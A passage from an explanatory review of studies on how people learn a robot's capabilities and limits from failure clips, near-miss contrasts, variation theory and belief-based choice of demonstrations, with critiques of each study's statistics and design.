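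The researchers analysed responses from 77 of the 82 participants, excluding those who had done badly on a quiz about the game or rushed through the survey. Each participant saw six kinds of summary, each showing all three agents side by side. Participants said where each agent spent its time and where it needed practice. They also rated whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The researchers wanted participants to believe that the agents were human players, so expectations about human players may have influenced their answers.

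The table shows how far the ratings were from the agents' test records, on a scale from 0 (a match) to 1 (complete divergence). The last two columns, which use a different formula, show how well people judged the three agents relative to one another.

| Clips shown | Optimized: level | Optimized: help | High-vision: level | High-vision: help | Relative level | Relative need for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
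| Maxima | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
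| Frequent and infrequent | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each kind | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Single sequence | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Difficult moments changed people's judgements most. Ratings given after minima and uncertain moments most often differed significantly from those given after other kinds of moment. These moments also helped people assess the high-vision agent, whose abilities were limited. People's ratings of the level it could reach were much closer to the truth after minima (0.48) than after maxima (0.95).

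The same moments misled people about the other agents when shown alone. Viewers underestimated the optimized agent, and minima made all three agents seem to fail about equally. A frog hit by a car looks much the same whether the agent usually reaches level 1 or level 5.

Summaries that mixed good and bad moments did better on several measures. With two of the mixtures, people rated how much help the optimized agent needed almost correctly (0.04), compared with 0.31 for maxima alone and 0.40 for minima alone. All three mixtures also showed which agents needed more help than others, although maxima alone did so equally well. But minima alone gave people a better idea of the high-vision agent's level than any mixture did. When people said where the optimized agent needed practice, the mixture of maxima and minima produced the worst answers of all eleven summaries (0.47). Frequent and infrequent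 clips together did well on that question for both the optimized agent (0.01) and the high-vision agent (0.04). Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that no single kind of summary suits every agent.

The table leaves out separate ratings of the fear-water agent because its distances were 0.98 or 0.99 for every summary. The formula would have produced a value near 1 whatever people answered, though the researchers attribute the distances to the agent's monotonous behaviour. The formula compares the spread of people's ratings with the spread in the agent's record. This agent never got past level 1 and lost all three lives in every game, so its record had no spread, whereas people's ratings always vary.

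Their measure of where an agent needs practice has a related flaw, because it counts the deaths in each region. The fear-water agent never enters the river and so cannot die there, which means a viewer who correctly saw that it needed practice on the river would have received a poor score. A collection of accidents likewise leaves out failures in which a robot avoids part of its task.

### Confusion is not learning

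People also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The kind of summary had no significant overall effect (p = 0.047, when Sequeira and Gervasio required a value below 0.01). People were most confident after seeing the single sequence and least confident after seeing the summary with one clip of each kind. A follow-up comparison of these two gave p = 0.00075, but the difference is only suggestive because it was the largest among 55 possible pairs and the overall test had missed the threshold.

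People who saw one clip of each kind judged the agents' relative level and need for help worse (0.52 and 0.24) than people who saw the single sequence (0.12 and 0.02), so their lower confidence was not a sign of learning. Sequeira and Gervasio describe accuracy with the mixed summary as poor overall, although it was among the better ones for judging where the agents spent their time. They suspect that so many kinds of clip confused people, and that the rare and uncertain moments made the agents look worse than they were.

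A viewer may lose confidence because they discovered an error in their mental model of the robot, or because the clips do not seem to fit together. Only the first gives reason to expect better predictions afterwards.

Booth and colleagues suggest why varied clips may not be enough. In the education theory they draw on, learners study simpler contrasts first and see everything vary at once only in the last stage. Sequeira and Gervasio propose a simpler remedy, a short description of what each clip is meant to show.

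### What was the robot trying to do?

Many failures reveal little because the robot stops before its aim is clear. If it reaches for a cup and halts, an observer may not know whether the cup is too heavy, the robot has crashed, or it is waiting for permission. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, devised a way for a robot to show both what it is trying to do and why it can't. The hand stays where it got stuck, while the elbow, shoulder and base move as the hand would have moved. A robot that cannot lift a cup, for example, keeps hold of it and raises its elbow.

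A program calculates this motion by minimising a cost, together with a term that keeps the motion smooth:

Σ_b −‖v_b‖ ‖v‖ (cos θ_b)ᵏ

Here v is the movement the hand should have made, v_b is the movement of body part b, and θ_b is the angle between them. The cost is lowest when the body parts move a long way in the right direction, and a larger k gives direction more weight. The robot makes the attempt quickly, returns at a moderate speed and repeats this twice.

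Kwon and colleagues showed 120 people videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a heavy cup or pushing an immovable shelf. Half saw the new motion. The others saw the robot approach, stop, back off and try again, with the same timing and number of attempts. Of those who saw the new motion, 95% ranked the correct goal first out of four, compared with 60% of the others. The benefit was greatest for the two pushing tasks, because the goal is hard to infer from a hand resting on a shelf but fairly obvious when the robot reaches for a cup.

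People also identified the cause more accurately, with the true cause rising from an average rank of 3.02 out of five to 1.98. Even people who understood the motion might not have put the true cause first, because one of the alternatives was that the robot was not strong enough, which is hard to distinguish from the cup being too heavy. Felt understanding rose along with measured understanding, as people found the robot's goal easier to tell. They also trusted the robot more and were more willing to work with it. However, the study tested only whether people understood the failure they had watched, not whether they could predict what else the robot could lift. The method also works only when the hand cannot move to its target, so it cannot express a failure to see or grasp an object.

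Viewers may not recognise a failure. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 326 people to bet either on a robot arm putting a plastic bottle in the trash or on a coin toss. They combined each bet with the person's confidence in it to get a score from −5 to 5. The average score fell by 3.40 after a video in which the arm failed to grip the bottle, and by 2.46 after one in which it froze. It fell by only 0.67 when the arm threw away a stapler instead, and rose by 0.19 when it threw away a reusable thermos. Of those who saw the thermos video, 42% thought the arm had succeeded.

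The evidence that the type of failure matters was weak after correction for multiple tests (q = 0.068). Still, the pattern suggests that smooth movement towards the wrong goal alarms people less than clumsy movement towards the right one. If so, people may overlook failures in which a robot moves smoothly but does the wrong thing, such as driving across a flower bed. The experiment can't show whose bets were accurate, because the researchers staged each outcome by controlling the arm remotely, so it had no success rate of its own to compare the bets with.

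### How often does it fail?

Clips of a robot's failures show where it fails but not how often. Suppose one delivery robot gets stuck in 20% of yards with wet grass and another in 80%. Ten clips of the first robot stuck on wet grass could look the same as ten clips of the second.

Choosing more typical examples does not prevent viewers from misjudging how often a robot fails. In the earlier illustration of Zhou and colleagues' method, about 70% of the examples show wet grass, although it covers only 9% of yards. A viewer who mistakes the share of clips for the share of deliveries will expect trouble far more often than it occurs. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) presents a method that samples failures in proportion to how likely they are. This shows which failures are most common, but not what fraction of all runs end in failure.

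Simply running the robot many times would give that fraction, but rare failures require an enormous number of runs. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) uses a more efficient approach. In importance sampling, the researcher simulates conditions that make failures common and then corrects for having done so:

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ p(τᵢ)/q(τᵢ)

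Here n is the number of runs, fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities of run i in normal use and in the simulation. Suppose the researcher simulates 1,000 deliveries with wet grass in 90% of yards instead of 9%, and the first robot gets stuck 180 times. Each failure counts as a tenth of a failure, because wet yards are ten times as common in the simulation as in normal use. The estimated failure rate is therefore 18 in 1,000, or 1.8%.

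Sheidlower and colleagues tested whether such figures help people more than descriptions of failures do. They used data from 16 real household tasks and analysed answers from 101 people. Before each task, participants saw some combination of four items: an estimated success rate for the task, a likely failure, the success rate on a similar task, and a real failure from that similar task. They then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing, drawn at random according to the robot's true success rate.

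All four items, including the failure descriptions, made people feel better informed, though success rates had a larger effect. The researchers inferred people's predictions from their confidence, counting anyone who agreed that they were confident of success as predicting it and everyone else as predicting failure. By this measure, only the estimated success rate significantly improved accuracy, to 61.9%. So failure descriptions raised felt understanding but did not detectably improve measured understanding.

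Even 61.9% is slightly below what someone could expect to score by predicting success every time, since the robots succeeded about 66% of the time on average. This may be partly because the researchers counted neutral answers as predictions of failure. Participants also predicted only *whether* the robot would succeed. Someone who has read that it may drop a vase might be ready to catch the vase, even if their predictions are no better. The researchers also presented real success rates as the robot's own estimates, and an actual robot may judge itself less accurately.

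Few recent studies test whether seeing a robot fail helps people predict its behavior. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) measures how well people predict a robot's actions in new environments, but it uses deliberately wrong demonstrations instead of real failures.

Sheidlower and colleagues recommend reporting both success rates and failure cases, including the most common failures and the worst. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding overall performance figures to video summaries. For the delivery robot, a useful caption would give its failure rate on all deliveries and on wet grass, and say that the clips were chosen because they show failures. It should also give the number of attempts. A robot that succeeds in four of five attempts has an 80% success rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%.

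## How does a near miss show where a robot's rule stops?

A clip of the delivery robot stuck on wet grass shows that it can fail there, but not how wet the grass must be. To find that out, a viewer would need to see two yards that differ only slightly, one that the robot crosses and one where it gets stuck. AI researchers first used such near misses to teach computers.

### Learning what an arch is

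In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, Winston (1970) studied how a program could learn a concept from a few well-chosen cases. Forty years later, in *Lecture 15* of an MIT course, he taught students the method with a toy arch, in which two upright blocks support a third.

The program works from a description of the blocks and the relations between them, such as "the left post supports the top". The description leaves out heights, materials and surface blemishes. The first arch is the initial model. The teacher then presents the same blocks with the posts no longer supporting the top, and says this is not an arch. The program compares the two descriptions and finds only one kind of difference, the missing support, so it changes "supports" to "must support" in its model. Four more examples follow.

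| What the teacher shows | Arch? | What the program concludes |
|---|---|---|
| The posts do not support the top | No | The posts must support the top |
| The posts touch each other | No | The posts must not touch |
| The top is red instead of white | Yes | The top may be red or white |
| The top is blue | Yes | Any colour will do, if only these three exist |
| The top is a wedge instead of a brick | Yes | The top may be a brick or a wedge |

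The program uses the two near misses to make its model stricter and the three arches to make it looser. A program given only arches could not determine whether an arch must have a gap between its posts.

The method works because each example changes very little. If the teacher had removed the support and pushed the posts together at the same time, the program could not have determined which change spoiled the arch. The method also depends on what the program's descriptions include. If they leave out materials, the program cannot learn that arches must be made of stone, however good the near misses are.

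Even the first conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. The near miss removed both posts at once, so it shows only that a top without any support does not make an arch. To show that each post is necessary, the teacher would have to remove them one at a time.

### Two cups, four points apart

A robot's rule often stops at a point on a scale. Suppose a cup's fill level can range from 0 to 100, and a robot carries the cup quickly below some threshold and slowly above it. A viewer who does not know the threshold sees the robot carry a cup at 30 quickly and a cup at 80 slowly. The threshold must lie within the 50 points between them.

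Random examples narrow this range slowly. Suppose the threshold and the fill levels of n example cups are all random, with every level equally likely. Together they are n + 1 random points, which divide the scale into n + 2 gaps with an average length of 100/(n + 2). After seeing the cups, the viewer knows only that the threshold lies somewhere in the two gaps on either side of its true position. On average, therefore,

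points left = 100 × 2/(n + 2)

Suppose a robot carries cups quickly below some threshold and slowly above it. Seeing how it carries two random cups narrows the threshold to a range of 50 points on average, and it would take 48 random cups to narrow that range to 4 points. A single pair of cups at 48 and 52 also narrows it to 4 points, provided that the robot carries the first quickly and the second slowly.

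The comparison is a little unfair, because whoever chose the pair already knew roughly where the threshold was. Two cups placed at random, four points apart, would fall on opposite sides of the threshold only about 4% of the time. But the robot's designer can find the threshold by testing a cup at 50, then one at 25 or 75, and so on. Each test halves the remaining range, so five tests narrow it to about 3 points, and viewers who see the near miss learn the result without repeating the search.

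The calculation assumes that the robot has only one threshold. If it also does not lift cups above 90, the pair at 48 and 52 does not reveal this, whereas a random cup has a one-in-ten chance of doing so. The calculation also assumes that the robot behaves consistently, because a policy that draws its actions at random might carry the two cups differently by chance.

The fill level must also be the only thing that differs. Suppose the cup at 48 is a plastic beaker and the one at 52 is a china mug with a handle. The slower motion could then be due to the fill level, the material, the handle or any combination of them, which makes seven possible explanations. Even if the cups are otherwise identical, the pair shows the threshold only for cups of that type.

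If these assumptions hold, the pair narrows the threshold to a 4-point range, whether or not viewers know how the designer chose the cups. This knowledge matters much more with a wider pair. Suppose the robot carries a cup at 20 quickly and a cup at 50 slowly, which leaves a 30-point range. A viewer who knows that 50 is the lowest level at which the robot slows down knows the threshold exactly. But if the designer picked the second cup at random, a viewer who assumes that 50 is the lowest such level will be sure of a threshold that may be almost 30 points too high.

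A viewer may also overestimate how often the robot operates near its limits. Booth and colleagues give the example of a worker who shares a workspace with a robot arm. Showing the worker how far the arm can reach would make them too cautious, because the arm seldom reaches that far.

### What is it worth to know how a contrast was chosen?

In *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples*, Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025) calculate how many questions an ideal learner needs. In each round, the learner picks a case, such as a cup at 20, and finds out what the robot does with it. The learner also receives a contrasting case, in which the robot normally does the opposite. Because the learner knows the rule for selecting contrasts, it can discard any hypothesis that would have led to a different contrast.

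A learner can find a single threshold with one question if the contrast is always the nearest possible one, because that contrast lies at the threshold. In a weaker version, the learner names a distance and may receive *any* contrast within it. The number of questions then grows in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the error the learner will accept. It grows just as fast without any contrasts, because the learner can halve the range with each question. In this case, contrasts greatly reduce the number of questions only if the learner knows that they are the nearest ones.

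Contrasts can also greatly reduce the number of questions a learner needs when a rule combines several features. Suppose a robot slows down only for cups that have all the features on a list, such as being hot, full and without a lid. Working out which of m possible features are on the list can take m questions without contrasts, but it takes only one with the nearest contrast. The learner asks about a cup with none of the features and is shown the most similar cup that makes the robot slow down, which has exactly the features on the list.

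A small change can remove this advantage. Mansouri and colleagues add one more feature that reverses every outcome, such as a switch on the robot that swaps fast and slow. The nearest contrast to any cup may now be the same cup with the switch flipped. The learner finds out nothing about the cup's other features from that contrast, and so again needs m questions. The researchers call this case extreme and somewhat unnatural, but nearest contrasts can also fail to help with more ordinary rules, such as a list of conditions that the robot checks in order ("if the cup is hot, go slowly; otherwise, if it has a lid, go quickly"). With ten features, the learner may need at least 255 questions to learn such a list, even if every contrast is the nearest one.

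A designer can also measure how near two cases are by counting how many of the learner's remaining hypotheses would classify them differently. Mansouri and colleagues do this for one family of rules, where a lower count means the cases are closer. The nearest contrast is then the one that the fewest hypotheses predicted, so it rules out as many as possible and the learner needs considerably fewer questions. Algorithms that choose a robot's demonstrations from a model of the viewer's beliefs apply a similar idea to people.

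Results for ideal learners can exaggerate how much the contrast itself teaches. If the designer and the learner may agree on any selection rule, the contrast can be just a code. For example, if they agreed that a blue cup means a threshold of 50, the learner would know the threshold after seeing one blue cup. Mansouri and colleagues accept that perfect knowledge of the selection rule is often too strong an assumption. The assumption is realistic when the same engineer programs both sides, as in software that writes programs and learns from counterexamples.

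A designer may also be unable to find the exact nearest contrast. *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples* (Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies contrasts that are only approximately the nearest, and whose possible error shrinks as the learner's question gets closer to the threshold. Suppose a question d points from the threshold produces a contrast that may be off by up to d²/400 points. From 40 points away, the contrast could be off by 4 points, but from 4 points away it could be off by only 0.04. By the paper's formula, the learner's first question narrows the threshold's possible range from 100 points to at most about 5, and the second narrows it to less than 0.02. Halving the range with each question would take 13 questions to narrow it that far.

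| Contrast the learner receives | Questions needed to find a threshold |
|---|---|
| None | Grows as log(1/ε) |
| Any within a chosen distance | Grows as log(1/ε) |
| Close to the nearest, with errors like those above | Grows as log log(1/ε) |
| Exactly the nearest | 1 |

Imperfect contrasts can still be very useful if their errors have a known limit. They are less useful if the errors are random and only their *average* has a limit, because the learner's error after a fixed number of questions is then usually small but occasionally very large. Ravari and colleagues' method guards against this by asking about both ends of the remaining range until the two contrasts nearly agree. A designer could do something similar for viewers by showing a second pair of cups. But when the boundary depends on several features at once, the learner cannot tell when its error has become small enough.

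These calculations describe learners that reason perfectly and choose their own questions. Most people who watch a robot's demonstrations do neither, so experiments are needed to test whether near misses help them.

### Evidence from people learning other subjects

Psychologists use *structural alignment* to explain how people learn from comparison. A person matches the parts of two cases that play the same role, which makes the shared structure and the remaining differences easier to see. With the two cups, the viewer matches cup with cup and route with route, and more easily notices the differences in fill level and speed.

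Studies reviewed by Booth and colleagues support the idea. Mathematics students who compared examples side by side learned more about both procedures and concepts than students who saw them one after another. Beginners learning to negotiate applied a principle to new cases better after comparing two cases than after studying them separately. Asking them to describe what the cases had in common helped most. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to help people apply what they have learned about relations to new cases.

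Most of this evidence concerns pairs of cases that share a principle. Such pairs show what different situations under a rule have in common, but a learner also needs cases outside the rule to see where it stops. Gick and Paterson asked in 1992 whether such contrasting examples help people form a general idea and apply it to new situations. According to a summary by Behaviorist Book Club, Williams and colleagues (2025) used pictures to teach adults a new concept. People who saw correct examples along with non-examples that closely resembled them did best on new pictures. Very different non-examples helped only a little, and people who saw only correct examples did worst.

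The order in which students get explanations and contrasting cases may also matter. *Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases* (Schwartz, Chase and colleagues, 2011) reports experiments in which adolescents studied physics topics such as density. The first experiment had 128 students. One group heard the concepts and formulas before practising on contrasting cases, and the other worked with the cases first. The researchers conclude that explaining first can undermine learning of the underlying structure, which leaves students less able to apply it elsewhere.

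Knowing how someone chose a pair of cups is different from knowing the threshold, so this need not conflict with the formal results, where the learner benefits from knowing more in advance. A caption could explain that the cups are as similar as they can be while still making the robot behave differently, and leave the viewer to work out what changed. No robot study has tested this.

### Four steps, in a fixed order

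Booth and colleagues take their idea of contrast from variation theory, which has been tested in classrooms. The theory distinguishes *aspects*, such as fill level, from *features*, which are particular values, such as a fill level of 48. An aspect is critical if the learner must take account of it to understand the concept. In this theory, the learner should go through four steps in order for each critical aspect, which the cup-carrying robot can illustrate.

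| Step | What varies | What the viewer sees | What the viewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing | The same cup at 52, several times | Whether the robot behaves consistently |
| Contrast | Only the critical aspect | Identical cups at 48 and 52 | Where the behaviour changes |
| Generalisation | Everything else | Mugs, beakers and glasses, all at 52 | Whether other aspects matter |
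| Fusion | Everything | Different cups at many levels | Whether the rule holds in ordinary use |

The first three steps test assumptions behind the threshold calculation. Repetition can show that a robot acts at random, and generalisation can show that the threshold is different for china mugs. A viewer who saw only the pair at 48 and 52 would miss both.

Booth and colleagues report that teachers have used the theory successfully in subjects from Chinese characters to chemistry. They also describe experiments on variation in general. In one, students who practised on more varied geometry problems made less mental effort and did better on new problems. In another, students learned to solve statistical word problems best from several examples with the same structure but different surface details, and those who knew the least mathematics beforehand benefited most. Both experiments support varying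 the examples, but neither tested whether the four steps must come in this order.

Booth and colleagues reviewed 35 papers in which people learned about robots or taught them, to see how robot researchers use variation. None followed the full sequence. Many began with fusion, as when people gave feedback to a robot while its surroundings and policy were both changing. Others used generalisation, showing one policy in many environments, but didn't include a contrasting policy.

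In two of the studies, researchers also made comparison harder than necessary by asking people which of two clips they preferred when the clips started and ended in different situations. Booth and colleagues recommend giving both clips the same start or end, so that the remaining differences are easier to see.

The review contains no experiment, and the studies in the 35 papers were not designed to apply variation theory. Booth and colleagues' labels are interpretations that depend on what one thinks the learner is learning. Contrast can mean two slightly different situations if the lesson is one robot's rule, or two robots in the same situation if the lesson is what distinguishes this robot from others. Booth and colleagues admit that the theory does not specify how to choose and group the aspects, and that designers will have to experiment.

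One reviewed study indirectly supports changing one thing at a time. People physically corrected a robot's movements, and the robot learned better when it updated only the feature that had changed most. Booth and colleagues expect people to benefit in the same way when learning about a robot, but the correction study measured what the robot learned.

### A robot arm that moves its wrist first

In *Varying How We Teach* (2023), Horter, Glassman and colleagues tested the contrast step with a robot arm programmed to move in three ways. One resembled human motion. The other two turned the joints in sequence, one starting at the wrist and the other at the shoulder. Participants had to learn to recognise the wrist-first motion, which the researchers considered the hardest to predict.

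One group of 19 people watched the wrist-first motion to 14 different targets. A second group of 21 saw seven targets, and for each one they watched the wrist-first and shoulder-first motions side by side, with a label showing which was correct. Both groups watched 14 videos. A third group of 18 received no teaching. Everyone then answered six questions, each time choosing among videos of the three motions between the same start and end positions.

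| Teaching | All questions | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | – | – |
| Correct motions only | 52.4% | 57.1% | 50.0% |
| Correct and incorrect motions | 70.2% | 65.8% | 72.4% |

Guessing would have scored 33%. The untaught group scored far lower because they chose the humanlike motion almost 90% of the time. Teaching largely corrected the expectation that the robot would move like a human. People who had also seen incorrect motions did best, especially with new positions, even though they had seen the correct motion only half as many times as the other taught group.

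The statistical evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Horter and colleagues report p = 0.08 for all questions and p = 0.01 for new positions. These values match one-sided tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction. The usual two-sided tests would roughly double them. The test for new positions also appears to treat each person's two scores as if they came from different people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

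The design also gave the contrast group an advantage. The shoulder-first motion was one of the two wrong answers to every question, and only this group had seen it labelled as wrong. They may have learned to reject that motion without getting better at predicting the correct one. A fairer test would include a wrong motion that neither group had seen, or ask people to predict the arm's path without offering options. The researchers did not ask how well people felt they understood the robot, and they left the further steps of generalisation and fusion for future work to test.

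### Near misses for a text-labelling program

*Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies both theories to a larger software system, Mocha, which people use to teach a program to label sentences. The program learns readable patterns from a person's labels. After seeing "Breakfast was delicious" labelled as a comment on the product, for example, it might look for "delicious" or "good". Mocha then has a language model change a few words so that the sentence still matches the pattern but probably deserves a different label. The phrase "good but overpriced" matches because it contains "good", but it is about price. The new sentence is a near miss that shows where the program's pattern is too broad.

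Eighteen people used three versions of the tool for 25 minutes each. The first version generated its sentences without variation theory. The second used near misses based on the theory. The third used the same near misses but showed the changed words in black and the rest in grey, so people could easily compare each sentence with the original.

People labelled groups of sentences significantly faster with the third version than with either of the other two (p < 0.0001). They also felt that they had learned more about the data (p = 0.02 compared with the first version and p = 0.007 compared with the second). Near misses alone, in the second version, gave no significant advantage over the first version on either measure. The benefit appeared only when the display also made the differences easy to see. This fits the idea of structural alignment, although people rated all three versions as requiring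 about the same mental effort.

The program itself learned more when its training included the near misses that people had labelled. Its F1 score, which reflects both wrong and missed labels, rose for 16 of the 18 participants, and the average across all 18 rose from 0.52 to 0.72. But adding these sentences also made the training set larger, which may explain some of the improvement.

It is less clear whether people came to understand the program better. They rated what they had learned about the data and described their experience in interviews, but did not have to predict how the program would label new sentences. One participant, however, noticed that the program had learned to label sentences as fearful if they contained "sister" or a similar word. They looked for sentences that fitted this pattern but expressed other emotions, and labelled them accordingly. The program eventually stopped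 relying on this pattern and began to use words such as "frighten" instead.

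## How can a robot choose the example a person most needs?

How much a near miss teaches depends on what the viewer already believes. Someone who thinks the delivery robot always avoids mud learns little from watching it avoid another patch, but would learn a lot from seeing it drive through one. A program can therefore estimate what the viewer believes and look for a trip that would surprise them. This requires a model of how people learn from what they see.

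Lee and colleagues assume that viewers infer the reward function by inverse reinforcement learning and then use it to predict what the robot will do elsewhere. They also assume that viewers know which features affect the reward, such as mud and steps, and only have to work out the *weights*, the points each feature adds or subtracts. Telling people the weights would be quicker, but Lee and colleagues argue that people may struggle to work out the best route from a list of numbers, especially a long one.

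### What one trip rules out

A viewer can compare the robot's route with any other route it could have taken. If the robot maximises its return, its own route must score at least as well as the other one:

w · (μ_robot − μ_other) ≥ 0

Here w is the list of weights, and μ lists how much of each feature a route contains, such as its number of muddy squares and steps. The left-hand side is the sum of the differences, each multiplied by its weight. The two yards from the delivery example give two inequalities.

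| | First yard | Second yard |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's route | No mud, 6 steps | 1 muddy square, 4 steps |
| Other route | 1 muddy square, 4 steps | No mud, 8 steps |
| Difference | −1 muddy square, +2 steps | +1 muddy square, −4 steps |
| Inequality | −w_mud + 2w_step ≥ 0 | w_mud − 4w_step ≥ 0 |
| If each step costs 1 point | Mud costs at least 2 points | Mud costs at most 4 points |

The true mud penalty is 3 points, which satisfies both. Lee and colleagues describe two mud patches in their second yard, but the robot's choice of the direct route fits its weights only if that route incurs the penalty once. Two penalties would lose 6 points, while the detour loses only 4.

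The weights that satisfy such an inequality form a half-space, with a flat boundary between them and the weights that the trip rules out. Multiplying every weight by ten would not change any of the robot's trips, so only the ratios between the weights matter. Lee and colleagues therefore treat the possible weights as points on the surface of a sphere, and measure how informative a trip is by how little of the surface remains possible after it.

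When only mud and steps matter, the sphere becomes a circle. A viewer who assumes from the start that steps carry a penalty has half the circle, or 180 degrees, left to consider. The first trip reduces this to about 27 degrees and the second to about 13. These figures may not match how uncertain a person is, since the 27 degrees include every mud penalty that is at least twice the step penalty.

### The most informative trips can teach no more

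A robot could show people the few trips that together leave the smallest area. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) tested this with 54 people, who saw two or three demonstrations for each of three tasks. People who saw the most informative demonstrations predicted 61% of routes correctly, compared with 65% for medium and 67% for low information, but these differences were not significant (p = 0.30). They also rated their demonstrations as the least informative. Felt understanding seems to have fallen without any gain in measured understanding.

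A second experiment, with 108 people and five demonstrations per task, varied how the demonstrations looked. For some people, the program chose uncluttered scenes and kept the layout as similar as possible from one demonstration to the next, so that they could more easily connect a change in the robot's route with its cause. For others, it did the opposite. The uncluttered, similar scenes raised accuracy on the hardest tests from 31% to 45% (p < 0.001), which supports the general idea behind near misses. However, people who saw them reported more mental effort and puzzlement.

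Lee and colleagues suspect that their questions were too vague. One participant, for example, mentioned the effort of remembering that they could quit. But both groups answered the same questions, so vague wording alone does not explain why their ratings differed.

### Finding a trip that will surprise the viewer

The 2021 method judged each trip by comparing it with routes that most people would never consider. It changed one move in the robot's route, then let the robot's own policy finish the trip. In the second yard, this can produce a route that first avoids the mud and later drives through it, which no set of weights would favour. Someone who has just watched the robot avoid mud is more likely to expect a complete detour, which changing one move does not produce.

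In 2022, Lee and colleagues replaced these routes with ones the viewer might expect. Their program samples from the range of weights the viewer might believe. For each possible demonstration, it works out the route that each sampled belief predicts. Wherever a prediction differs from the robot's real route, the difference gives an inequality that rules out some weights. The program shows the demonstration that shrinks the area of remaining weights by the largest factor, updates its estimate of what the viewer believes, and repeats until no demonstration would shrink the area further.

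Suppose a viewer has seen only the first yard and might believe that mud counts as 2.5, 5 or 10 steps. The program can choose from three new yards, each with one muddy square on the direct route.

| Extra steps in the detour | Robot's route | Belief: 2.5 steps | Belief: 5 steps | Belief: 10 steps | Beliefs ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Detour | Detour | Detour | Detour | None |
| 4 | Through mud | Through mud | Detour | Detour | 5 and 10 |
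| 6 | Through mud | Through mud | Through mud | Detour | 10 |

The yard with a four-step detour rules out the most, shrinking what remains by a factor of 2.1 on the arc measure. The yard with a six-step detour shrinks it by a factor of 1.6, and the one with a two-step detour does not shrink it at all.

The same calculation shows which tests will be hard. A test is harder when fewer of the viewer's likely beliefs predict the right route. For example, a viewer who believes that a muddy square is as bad as 2.5 extra steps will predict correctly in all three yards above, but not in a yard with three muddy squares in a row and a detour of eight extra steps. They will expect the robot to drive through, because they think the mud is as bad as 7.5 extra steps. For the robot it is as bad as 9, so it takes the detour.

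### Better on hard tests, worse on easy ones

Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people for their 2022 study and analysed data from 212, excluding four who performed unusually badly. Participants learned three tasks: the delivery task, one with two kinds of tile that penalised the robot, and one in which the robot could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for moving. Abstract shapes stood in for mud and other objects so that people could not rely on prior knowledge of those objects. After five or seven demonstrations per task, each person predicted the robot's route in two easy, two medium and two hard environments.

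People's answers on easy tests were correct 83% of the time with belief-based selection and 90% of the time with the older method (p = 0.002). On hard tests, they were correct 44% of the time with belief-based selection and 37% of the time with the older method (p = 0.048). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two methods (p = 0.49).

Half of the people in each condition also learned about the features gradually, first seeing how the robot weighed one pair, such as mud and steps, then another pair, and finally all three features together. Gradual teaching had no significant effect overall, but the results for the four groups show where the loss on easy tests came from.

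| How the program chose demonstrations | Features introduced gradually | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one move | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| Changing one move | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Viewer's likely beliefs | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Viewer's likely beliefs | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

The whole loss came from people who saw belief-based demonstrations about all the features at once. Those who met the features gradually did as well as anyone on easy tests and scored highest on hard ones. Surprising examples may therefore harm people's grasp of the basics only when they come too quickly. However, the comparison is slightly uneven because in two of the three tasks, the researchers gave the group that scored 75% somewhat less informative demonstrations so that every group would see the same number of them.

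Belief-based selection also required more mental effort from people (p = 0.03), who replayed the demonstrations slightly more often and took longer on the tests. The group with gradual features reported the most effort, with a median of 3 out of 5 compared with 2 for each of the other groups.

These results provide little evidence about whether surprising examples lower felt understanding. Ratings of how informative the demonstrations were did not differ significantly (p = 0.08), but there could still be a modest difference. Mental effort also differs from felt understanding, since someone can work hard at a lesson and finish it sure they understood it. The most relevant measure was people's confidence in each prediction. Confidence fell as the tests became harder and accuracy dropped from 86% to 71% and then 40%, so people had some idea of which answers were more likely to be wrong. But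 Lee and colleagues do not report whether confidence differed between the two ways of choosing demonstrations.

### Checking what the viewer has learned

A program that chooses every demonstration in advance cannot detect when a viewer has misunderstood one. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, suggest that this is why people did poorly on the easy tests, since the 2022 lessons may have moved on before they had grasped the early ideas. Their newer program tests people during the lesson and adjusts its estimate of what they believe.

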